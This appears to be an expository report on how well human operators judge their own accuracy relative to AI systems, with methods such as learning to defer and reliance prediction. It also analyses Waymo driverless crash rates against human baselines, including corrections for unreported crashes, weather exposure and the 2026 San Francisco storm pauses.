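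Other evidence is mixed on whether people notice how well they are doing. *The influence of trust, self-confidence and task difficulty on automation use* describes a small body of research in which the choice to use automation depended on trust and self-confidence, but not on the automation's accuracy or the difficulty of the task. *Cognitive Modeling of Automation Adaptation in a Time Critical Task* (Morita, Miwa and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment that found the opposite. In it, 63 people kept a simulated vehicle on a winding line. The experimenters set the success rates of both the participants' own commands and the automatic ones, each between 30% and 70%. People used the automation more when it worked better and when their own commands failed more often. Their choices may have followed performance so closely because they could see at once when the vehicle left the line, a signal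 that a drone inspector doesn't get.

The best-known claim about inaccurate self-confidence is the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who are bad at a task overestimate themselves most. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested whether the effect makes people reject good advice. In the study, 249 online participants answered logic questions with help from an AI that was right two-thirds of the time. After six questions, they estimated how many they had got right.

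| Participant's estimate | Share correct | Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | 72% | 50% |
| Accurate | 61% | 53% |
| Too high | 45% | 32% |

He and colleagues conclude that people who overestimate themselves rely too little on AI. Their design makes this hard to establish, because the same six answers determined both the score and the size of the misjudgement. Suppose everyone has a 57% chance on each question, close to the study's average, and everyone guesses that they got four right. Anyone who happened to get fewer than four right would count as overestimating themselves, and anyone who got more would count as underestimating. By chance alone, the underestimators would average 86%, the accurate group 67% and the overestimators 41%. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since someone who rejects correct advice gets a lower score and may count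 as overestimating themselves for that reason.

The same problem affects the second half of the study, in which some participants received a tutorial that showed them their mistakes. The average error in their self-assessments fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. But accuracy fell from 73% to 55% among those who had underestimated themselves, and rose from 46% to 51% among those who had overestimated themselves. He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial made the underestimators feel superior to the AI. A simpler explanation is that both groups moved back towards the average of 57% as their luck changed. Participants also judged answers they had given after seeing the AI's advice, so the study provides little evidence of how well people know their unaided ability, P_man.

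Other results show that it is risky to estimate operators' performance from their confidence alone. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants working alone got 37% of the answers right, and they learned that the AI had historically been right about 76% of the time. Even so, each extra point of confidence in their own answer lowered the odds that they would adopt a conflicting recommendation by about 42%. When they could see the AI's answer, they got 49.8% right, far less than if they had accepted it every time. Adding explanations then increased their confidence but not their accuracy.

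An operator's stated confidence can be useful even when it is too high. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) defines perfect calibration as being right about 70% of the time when one reports 70% confidence. If an operator is right 75% of the time when they report 90% confidence and 55% of the time when they report 70%, a program can use checked answers to find the 15-point gap and subtract it. This correction is impossible if confidence is unrelated to success. In the ChatBench experiment, workers' stated confidence did help a simulated rule choose between their answers and GPT-4o's.

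The timing of the question also matters. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* summarises research by Fernandes and colleagues in which people with AI help scored about three points higher but overestimated their scores by about four. To learn about P_man, the program should therefore ask before it shows the system's answer, and ask about the current image rather than general ability.

### Estimating the chance of success on each case

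Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, took a different approach after a small test in which people's self-confidence was statistically unrelated to their accuracy. They built a simple model of how each person decides, then ran it on past cases with known answers. The task was to predict whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year from their age, education, occupation, marital status and working hours. The estimate took four steps:

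1. The person judged 20 cases without help.
2. A program fitted a decision tree to the 20 answers and turned it into if-then rules, such as a rule that predicts a high income for older people with many years of education.
3. The person corrected any rules that didn't match how they had decided.
4. For each new case, the program found the ten most similar past cases, applied the person's rules to them and counted how often the rules gave the right answer.

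More similar cases counted for more. For each of the ten, the program calculated:

w × (1 if the rules are right, 0 if they are wrong) + (1 − w) × 0.5, where w = 2 / (2 + distance)

The average of the ten values is the person's estimated chance of being right. If the rules are right on eight of the ten cases, and all ten are at a distance of 0.5, then w is 0.8 and the estimate is 0.74. If all ten are instead at a distance of 2, w is 0.5 and the estimate drops to 0.65. The further the cases are from anything in the data, the closer the estimate gets to 0.5.

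This method avoids several gaps in the operator's record. Everyone judged the same 20 cases, so nobody could pick the easy ones, and the program didn't need the correct answer to the case being judged. It did need a large set of similar cases with known answers, and a task simple enough to express as rules. Ma and colleagues note that tasks with images or text would need another kind of model.

In a test with 30 people, the edited rules predicted 80.7% of each person's next 20 answers. The unedited rules predicted 77.5%, so the edits may have added little. The correlation between people's estimated and actual accuracy was 0.48, but the true relationship may be stronger, because 20 answers measure a person's accuracy only to within about ten percentage points. When only the person or only the AI was right, comparing the person's estimated chance of being right with the AI's confidence identified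 the correct one 76.4% of the time. Trusting the AI whenever its confidence exceeded 70% did so 66.7% of the time.

The main experiment had 293 participants, of whom 289 passed the attention checks. After the first 20 cases, each person judged 20 more with one of five interfaces. The AI alone got 70% of these right.

| Interface | What participants saw | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Human Only | No AI | 72.1% |
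| AI Confidence | The AI's answer and its confidence | 72.0% |
| Direct Display | The AI's answer and both estimated chances of being right | 75.8% |
| Adaptive Workflow | The AI's answer at once if the AI had the better chance, otherwise only after they had answered | 76.7% |
| Adaptive Recommendation | An explanation every time, but the AI's answer only if the AI had the better chance | 75.4% |

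All three interfaces that used the estimate of the person's performance did better than people alone and the AI alone. Only Adaptive Workflow was significantly better than AI Confidence (p = 0.027); the differences for the other two were not quite significant (p = 0.078). The gain came mainly from people following the AI less often when it was wrong. Each participant saw the same six cases in which the AI was wrong, and with only six, different cases might have given a different result.

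The study also can't fully separate the effect of the estimate from the effect of the change in procedure. Answering first might help people even on randomly chosen cases. Since Human Only and AI Confidence both gave about 72%, alternating between them would probably have given 72% too, which suggests that the estimate helped. A group that had to answer first on randomly chosen cases would have separated the two effects.

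Of the people who saw the numbers in Direct Display, 23% doubted the estimates and 25% ignored them, a problem the other two interfaces avoided. People who often worked with the AI's answer hidden seemed to become sceptical, and did worse on cases where the AI was right despite low confidence. Ma and colleagues also kept each person's rules fixed during the second 20 cases, which is reasonable for a 20-minute session in which nobody learns the right answers, but not for a year of work.

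### Learning when to defer

If there are enough past cases, a program can skip the model of how the person decides and learn directly who should take which case. This is called learning to defer. The training data contain the system's output for each past case, the person's answer and the right answer. In the simplest version, the designer sorts the cases by the system's confidence and compares the two success rates in each band, as in this invented example with 1,000 images:

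| Software's confidence | Images | Software right | Person right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 600 | 96% | 88% |
| 70% to 90% | 250 | 82% | 84% |
| Below 70% | 150 | 58% | 80% |

The software alone gets 86.8% right and the person alone 85.8%. If the software handles the top band and the person handles the other two, together they get 90.6% right. The person's lead in the middle band is smaller than its standard error, so the designer might leave those images to the software too. This would spare the operator 250 of their 400 images and lower accuracy by about half a percentage point.

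*Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared three sets of human answers with 13 image classifiers. Every classifier was more accurate overall, with scores between 84.5% and 90.0% compared with about 82% for people. But people were more accurate on images where the classifiers had low confidence, because human accuracy hardly depended on which images were difficult for the classifiers. When Liu and colleagues instead sorted images by how long people took or how much people disagreed, the images that were hard for people were also hard for the classifiers. A rule that hands over whatever people find difficult would therefore gain much less.

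CoDoC, which Google researchers described in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, applied this idea to medical scans. It learned for which AI scores the clinician was more reliable, using the AI's score, the clinician's decision and the true diagnosis for each past scan, but not the scan itself. On past mammograms from British screening, it reduced false alarms by 25% compared with the usual double reading, without missing more cancers, and would have cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. These figures come from old cases in which clinicians had read every scan. In use, clinicians would see only the scans that CoDoC left to them. They might read those differently, and there would be no record of how well they could have read the rest. Anyone retraining CoDoC would then face the problem of a selective record again.

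A learned rule can also fail when conditions change. If it was trained in clear weather to treat high confidence as a sign of a correct answer, it will leave foggy images to software that is still confident but only guessing, as small vision-language models were in simulated fog. A new operator can cause a similar problem. In *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer* (2025), Strong, Saha and colleagues found that earlier methods of adapting to a new expert did poorly when that expert behaved unlike those in the training data. They used a Bayesian method to model the expert's behaviour and got better results on several sets of medical images.

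*AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which an algorithm chooses what information a person sees, and the person gradually learns to use it. Familiar information leads to better decisions now, but unfamiliar information that is more informative leads to better decisions later, so the algorithm should choose it more often the more those later decisions matter. Deferral involves a similar choice. If a rule gives the software every foggy image because a trainee is still bad at them, the trainee will not improve.

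A rule can learn faster if the person's confidence is informative. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves this for yes-or-no outcomes when the AI's and the person's confidence are perfectly aligned. Roughly, this means the outcome becomes more likely as either the AI or the person grows more confident of it. Confidence was unrelated to accuracy in the small test by Ma and colleagues, which suggests that designers should check this condition before relying on it.

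### Predicting what the operator will choose

Some programs predict whether the operator will use the system, rather than how well the operator would do without it. Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, built one, Pred-RC, to decide when to show people an AI's confidence. For each of 60 images of distorted letters, participants either typed the letters themselves or left the image to an AI that was right half the time overall. A neural network used each person's earlier choices and experiences to predict the probability that they would choose the AI, with and without seeing its confidence. Pred-RC then showed the confidence only if this would bring the probability closer to the AI's chance of success on that image.

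The network predicted up to 81.6% of choices correctly. In a test with 52 new participants, people matched their choices to the AI's successes about as well when Pred-RC left out many of the confidence displays, but they did worse when a program left out displays at random.

The target itself is questionable, as Fukuchi and Yamada partly acknowledge, because it ignores how well the person would do. Participants were right on 84.4% of the images they kept. Suppose they would do equally well on an image where the AI has a 60% chance. Pred-RC would aim for a 60% probability of choosing the AI, which gives an expected success rate of about 70%. Typing the letters by hand would give 84%. (The 84.4% probably overstates P_man for the other images, since two participants said they used the AI when they weren't confident in their own answers.)

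Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, predict reliance from a simulation of memory. Their task was to find a target in an aerial image with help from one of two assistants. The automated one answered immediately but was right only 70% of the time, while a human commander was always right but took five seconds. The model stores each experience as a situation, a choice and an outcome. When a similar situation comes up, it averages the stored outcomes to predict what each assistant will achieve, and chooses the better one. Memories count for more if they are similar, frequent or recent. How easily the model recalls an experience depends on:

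ln(sum of t^(−d) over all past occurrences)

Here t is the time since each occurrence and d sets how fast memories fade. With d at its usual value of 0.5, one failure a minute ago adds as much to the sum as ten failures 100 minutes ago. The model can therefore reproduce the behavior of an operator who stops using a good system after one recent mistake. Lebiere and colleagues report that the model's choices matched people's well and that its internal estimate of the automation's reliability was similar to people's ratings. They use the model to predict how people would react if, for example, an attacker removed information from the display.

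Morita and colleagues came closer to predicting both choice and performance. Their model steers the simulated vehicle itself, with realistic delays for seeing and pressing keys, and uses its past successes to learn when to switch to automatic control. It reproduced the overall trends in how much people used the automation and how well they stayed on the line. But the experimenters set how often manual commands failed, so the model didn't have to estimate P_man for a real driver.

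A warning system needs to predict both how accurate the operator would be and whether the operator will choose the software. If the operator would get 77% of foggy images right and the software 70%, a predicted 90% chance that the operator will choose the software is a reason to warn them, and a predicted 5% chance is a reason to stay silent. If the operator has become tired and would now get only 60% right, the 90% prediction is a reason to stay silent and the 5% prediction is a reason to warn them.

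## Crash records of driverless cars and human drivers

A program that estimates one operator's performance can use only that operator's record. A regulator deciding whether driverless cars may carry passengers needs an estimate for all the drivers in a city, and police records of their crashes cover billions of miles. Driverless taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, have now driven far enough for detailed comparisons with those drivers. The taxis crash much less often overall, but the records contain little evidence about driving in rain or fog.

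### Building a human crash baseline

A crash rate is an error rate per mile. The simplest human baseline is:

human crash rate = vehicles in police-reported crashes / miles driven

The formula counts vehicles because most crashes involve more than one. According to Waymo's public safety data page, the United States had 5.9 million police-reported crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A taxi fleet counts each of its own cars that crashes, so comparing its rate with 1.9 instead of 3.3 would make the fleet look almost twice as bad as it is.

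Researchers then match the human figures to the driverless ones:

1. **Place.** They use crashes and miles from the same cities, because crash rates differ between cities and are usually higher in dense districts.
2. **Road.** Waymo's driverless service didn't use freeways in its first years, so they leave out freeway crashes and freeway miles.
3. **Vehicle.** Waymo's researchers count only passenger vehicles, which leaves out lorries and buses.
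4. **Reporting.** They adjust for crashes that people never report to the police.

The last step, correcting for unreported crashes, makes the biggest difference. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes. Dividing the police figure by 0.68 to account for them raises the human rate by 47%. For crashes that only damage property, Waymo's page gives the unreported share as 60% in one place and 69.7% in another. Correcting for the first share would multiply the human rate by 2.5, and correcting for the second would multiply it by 3.3, so injury crashes allow a more reliable comparison.

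Companies that run driverless cars have to report far more than human drivers do. Until June 2025, NHTSA required these companies to report any physical contact, and one reported that a car had scraped its underside while turning into a car park.

### The insurance institute's study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, addressed the reporting problem by removing minor incidents from the companies' figures rather than adding unreported crashes to the human figures. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reduced 1,692 reports from 2021 to 2024 to 977 separate incidents, and then to 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. They read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had not had expensive sensors or a well-known brand.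 They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved driverless Waymo cars.

The study gives crash rates only for Waymo because no other company published its mileage in enough detail. Waymo's cars had 1.28 reportable crashes per million miles over about 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers in the same areas and years had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

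| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | People, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The Austin result is almost uninformative, because two crashes in roughly 560,000 miles are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.4 to 13 per million miles. In San Francisco, the human rate covers the whole urbanised area, including suburbs, while Waymo's cars probably spent most of their time in the dense centre. If so, the human rate is too low for the streets Waymo's cars drove on, and the 35% figure understates Waymo's advantage.

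The result depends heavily on the judgement about which crashes people would report. Waymo's driverless cars were in 372 of the 736 crashes. Counting all 372 would give 7.4 crashes per million miles, far above the human rate, and counting only the 25 clear cases would give 0.5. Waymo's lead would disappear if about 139 of the 308 Waymo crashes that the researchers rejected were reportable. That seems unlikely, because the companies' reports mention police involvement in only 16% of rejected crashes. If 16% of Waymo's rejected crashes were reportable, its rate would rise to about 2.3, still 44% below the human rate. The comparison is biased against Waymo in one respect, because real people often fail to report crashes that a reasonable person would report.

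Teoh and colleagues warn that their method can't continue for long, because reading every incident description is slow and the number of incidents grows with the fleets. The companies had removed details from nearly all the descriptions, and sometimes the entire text. No federal rule requires companies to publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate crash rates for companies that don't volunteer it. Teoh and colleagues recommend requiring mileage figures by month and location. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says that the present system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

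Nearly half of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside when they crashed. An empty car has no occupants to injure, which explains part of Waymo's 81% lower rate of injury crashes. That part of the reduction benefits the public but isn't evidence of better driving.

The human figures also include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. This makes the figures the right baseline for estimating what happens when driverless cars replace the current mix of drivers, but too easy a standard for judging whether the cars match a careful driver, like the reference driver in UN Regulation 157. Waymo has compared its software with a model of a sober driver who is watching the hazard. The company can't derive a crash rate from that model because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

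### Waymo's own figures

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers, covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. It divides crashes into 11 types, and Waymo's cars did not do significantly worse than human drivers in any of them. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where the rate of injury crashes was 96% lower than for human drivers (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%).

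The institute's study ends only a month earlier, so both analyses cover largely the same driving. Their agreement shows that the result holds under a different method, but not that it would hold for new miles. Both also depend on Waymo for the mileage and crash reports, though the law requires Waymo to file the crash reports.

Waymo's latest published figures cover 271.3 million miles up to June 2026, more than five times as many as the institute's study.

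| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | People, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The institute's figures for injury crashes were 0.28 for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers. Waymo's own figures for its cars and for human drivers are both about two and a half times as high, so the percentage reduction is almost the same. For its cars, Waymo counts any crash in which somebody alleges an injury, including many that the institute judged too minor for a police report. For human drivers, it adds the 47% for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most.

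Without the 47% increase for unreported crashes, the human rate for injury crashes would be 2.56, and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower instead of 82% lower. Waymo acknowledges that unreported crashes may be more or less common in its cities than nationally, and its confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty. The airbag figures show a large advantage for Waymo even without such a correction.

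The two human baselines differ most in San Francisco, where Waymo's is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and the institute's is 1.27. The adjustment for unreported crashes explains only a small part of this fivefold difference. Most of the rest presumably arises because Waymo's baseline covers drivers on the same dense streets its cars use, while the institute's covers drivers across the whole urban area. Waymo's cars have a lower crash rate than either baseline, but for a company with a smaller lead, the choice of baseline could determine whether its cars appear safer than human drivers.

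### What an overall rate shows about rain and fog

An overall crash rate averages over all the weather in which the cars drove, so it can reveal little about one condition. Suppose 5% of the 50 million miles in the institute's study were on wet roads. At the overall rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles, Waymo would have had about three crashes in those 2.5 million miles. Three crashes are compatible with a true rate anywhere between 0.25 and 3.5 per million miles, so the cars' crash rate on wet roads might be a fifth of their overall rate or almost three times as high.

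Teoh and colleagues report that two of the 64 crashes happened on wet roads. Interpreting that count requires the number of miles driven on wet roads, which they didn't have for Waymo or for people. About 5% of the human crashes were on wet roads. If people also drove about 5% of their miles on wet roads, they crashed about 4 times per million miles there, the same as their overall rate. The table compares Waymo's two wet-road crashes with the number expected at that rate.

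| Assumed share of Waymo's miles on wet roads | Wet miles | Crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 million | 10 | 2 |
| 2% | 1 million | 4 | 2 |
| 1% | 0.5 million | 2 | 2 |

In the first row, Waymo does clearly better, since chance alone would produce two or fewer crashes only about 0.3% of the time. The difference in the second row could easily be chance, and the third row shows no difference. A company that keeps its cars parked in bad weather could well be near the bottom of the table.

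Even a larger number of crashes can't show whether Waymo's cars do worse in the dark than in daylight unless we know how many miles they drove in each. Twenty-six of Waymo's 64 crashes, or 41%, happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human crashes. If Waymo drove 20% of its miles in the dark, its crash rate was 2.6 per million miles in the dark and 0.95 in daylight. If it drove half its miles in the dark, the rates were 1.0 in the dark and 1.5 in daylight.

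Waymo has since driven much further. If 5% of its 271.3 million miles were wet, we would expect about 51 injury crashes in those miles at the human rate and nine at Waymo's own rate, enough for a useful comparison. The main obstacle to comparing them in ordinary rain is now the lack of mileage broken down by weather. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes each car as a mobile weather station, so the company could probably publish its own miles by weather. Human miles by weather are harder to get, and Waymo names missing human mileage as the usual obstacle to a closer match.

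Dense fog is too rare even for this comparison. If one mile in a thousand were foggy, Waymo would have driven about 271,000 miles in dense fog, and even human drivers would be expected to have only one injury crash over that distance.

### Weighting by exposure

Waymo argues on its page that comparing drivers in the same places implicitly accounts for many driving conditions. This works for weather only if the driverless cars and the human drivers also drive in the same weather. The invented figures below show what can happen if they don't.

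| | Driverless miles | Crashes | Per million | Human miles | Crashes | Per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 95 million | 304 | 3.2 | 800 million | 2,400 | 3.0 |
| Rain | 5 million | 60 | 12.0 | 200 million | 2,000 | 10.0 |
| Total | 100 million | 364 | 3.64 | 1,000 million | 4,400 | 4.40 |

The driverless cars crash more often than people in both dry weather and rain, yet their overall crash rate is 17% lower. They look safer because they drive only 5% of their miles in the rain, when crashes are more common, while people drive 20% of theirs.

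Weighting human crash rates by the driverless cars' exposure, the amount they drove in each condition, removes the distortion. Over the same miles, people would have had 95 × 3.0 + 5 × 10.0 = 335 crashes. The driverless cars had 364, or 9% more.

The weights can also come from the miles people drove. If the driverless cars drove all 1,000 million of those miles, they would have 800 × 3.2 + 200 × 12.0 = 4,960 crashes, 13% more than people had. A regulator needs the first calculation to review a fleet's past record, and the second to decide whether the fleet should replace human drivers in all weather.

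The institute's figures allow the same correction for cities. More than half of Waymo's miles were in Phoenix, where people crash more often than in the other three cities. At each city's human crash rate, people driving Waymo's miles would have had about 192 crashes, or 3.84 per million miles instead of 4.06. This lowers Waymo's lead only from 68% to 67%, so the mix of cities hardly matters here. Waymo makes the same kind of correction for much smaller areas within each city.

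Weighting crash rates by weather requires the mileage driven in each condition. If the driverless cars had never driven in the rain, no weighting could show how they perform in it.

### Comparing crashes when mileage is missing

Some researchers compare crashes with other crashes, which avoids the need for mileage. Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) compared 2,100 crashes of automated cars with 35,113 crashes of human-driven ones, matching them on conditions such as whether the car was turning. According to Jang's summary of their results in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), automated cars had lower relative odds of a crash than human drivers in most matched situations, but their odds were 5.25 times as high at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as high in turns.

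These ratios could mean that low light shifts the advantage to people, but they could also reflect differences in when each group drives. Suppose 8% of automated cars' crashes and 2% of human drivers' crashes happen at dawn or dusk. The odds are 8 to 92 and 2 to 98, so the odds ratio is about 4.3. Automated cars could be worse in low light, but the ratio would be the same if they were exactly as good as people and did about four times as large a share of their driving at those hours. Matching crashes on other conditions makes them more alike, but we still don't know how many miles each group drove at dawn and dusk.

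The automated cars in the study included some with driver assistance, which a person has to supervise. Crashes in those cars reflect how well the person and the system work together, so the study's ratios don't describe driverless cars. Some of the data on automated cars came from company reports to California and NHTSA, which include very minor contacts, while the data on human drivers came from a state crash database.

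Jang's own comparison is confined to driverless operation and asks how the mix of crash types differs. It needs no mileage, so it can include every company that reports to NHTSA. A language model read the companies' descriptions and classified 828 crashes from 2021 to 2024, and Jang compared the driverless ones with a national sample of police-reported crashes. The mix differed in two ways under every definition of a reportable crash that Jang tried:

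- Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path had between 23% and 46% of the share they have among human crashes.
- Crashes involving only one vehicle had between 19% and 56% of their human share.

The result for turns seems to contradict Abdel-Aty and Ding's, but their category included other kinds of turns and their data included supervised cars. Jang doesn't try to reconcile the two results.

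A crash type's share can rise while its rate falls. In Waymo's latest figures, rear-end collisions make up about 48% of its injury crashes, compared with 17% in the human baseline. But Waymo had 88 of these crashes, compared with the 169 expected at the human rate. Their share rose because other types, especially collisions at intersections, fell much more.

Jang also found that in more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another car only about 12 times for every 100 times another car hit them. Human drivers hit another car from behind as often as another car hits them. The ratio would exaggerate the driverless cars' skill if they braked so abruptly that other cars hit them more often, but Jang found no sign of this in how the cars were moving.

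The language model is a weak point. It gave the right crash type for 74% of the crashes that Jang could check. Companies write the descriptions, and the model's classifications tended to reflect their point of view. In 26 crashes, the recorded contact areas showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven that way. Jang therefore used the contact areas for the rear-end result. If the model didn't mistake other crash types for turning crashes, it would have to miss more than half of all turning crashes to explain the whole difference in the result on turns.

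### Pauses in San Francisco's storms

Heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco on the morning of 18 November 2026. At about 10:20, a Waymo car stopped in front of water spouting from manholes on Oak Street and blocked one of the few passable lanes (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*). A passenger elsewhere in the city had been in a Waymo for an hour and a half, and the car had pulled over about ten times. Several cars caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Waymo had already reduced the number of cars because of the forecast, and it paused the service at around 11 a.m. (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*).

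Five days later, Waymo paused all rides from 4 a.m. on 23 November because severe storms and unusually high tides were forecast, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). City officials had asked people to avoid nonessential travel. Barmann's *Monday Morning Headlines* (2026) reports that the pause had no announced end date.

Waymo had paused service before. It stopped in San Francisco on Christmas Day 2025 after a flash flood warning (Small, 2025, *Waymo Shut Down San Francisco Robotaxis on Christmas*). In May 2026, it stopped in Atlanta while it worked on software for detecting flooded roads, and in Dallas and Houston during severe weather (Tolomia, 2026, *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service*).

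None of this contradicts the low crash rates. Stopping at the edge of a flood may be safest for the passenger, and a car that does so doesn't add to the crash count even if it blocks the street for an hour. Crash rates also leave out the incidents that led California to ban Waymo temporarily from freeways earlier in November, including one in which three cars drove into an active construction zone. Waymo said that none of the incidents caused a collision or an injury. A regulator who cares about blocked roads and delayed ambulances has to count those separately and decide how much weight to give them.

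Human drivers had trouble in the flood too. On the same morning, firefighters rescued two people from cars stranded in the water at another junction. But a handful of reports isn't enough to tell whether driverless cars or human drivers did better, because nobody knows how many of each tried to get through.

Pausing is a kind of safety margin, since it protects passengers from a car whose performance in a flood is uncertain. It protects them less if they then travel through the storm with a human driver, who may be better or worse than the driverless car. Pausing also prevents the driverless cars from producing data in the conditions where the comparison is most uncertain. The only driverless miles from 18 November come from the hours before the pause, when a smaller fleet was running.

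In an account of its work on bad weather, Waymo reports that its cars already handle rain and fog, and that it decides when they operate based on local conditions. It tests them in simulation, on closed courses and on public roads. These tests can reveal faults, but Waymo gives no crash rates by weather to compare with those of human drivers.

The human baseline for storms is also flawed, because the people who still drive are a selected group. Suppose careful drivers have 6 crashes per million miles in a storm and careless ones have 14, and that each group normally drives half the miles. If everybody drove as usual, the overall rate would be 10. But if a storm warning keeps three-quarters of the careful drivers and only a quarter of the careless ones at home, the careless drive three-quarters of the remaining miles and the measured rate rises to 12. A driverless car with a rate of 11 would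 then look safer than human drivers, although the city's usual mix of drivers would crash less often in the same storm.

The bias could also go the other way. If most of those still on the road are bus drivers, nurses who know the route well and others with long experience of bad weather, the measured rate will be lower than it would be for the usual mix of drivers. The rate a regulator needs again depends on whose trips the driverless cars would replace. If the cars would carry only people who would otherwise have driven themselves in the storm, the right figure in the example is 12. If the service would mainly replace careful drivers, the right figure is closer to 6, and a car with a rate of 11 should not be used in the storm.
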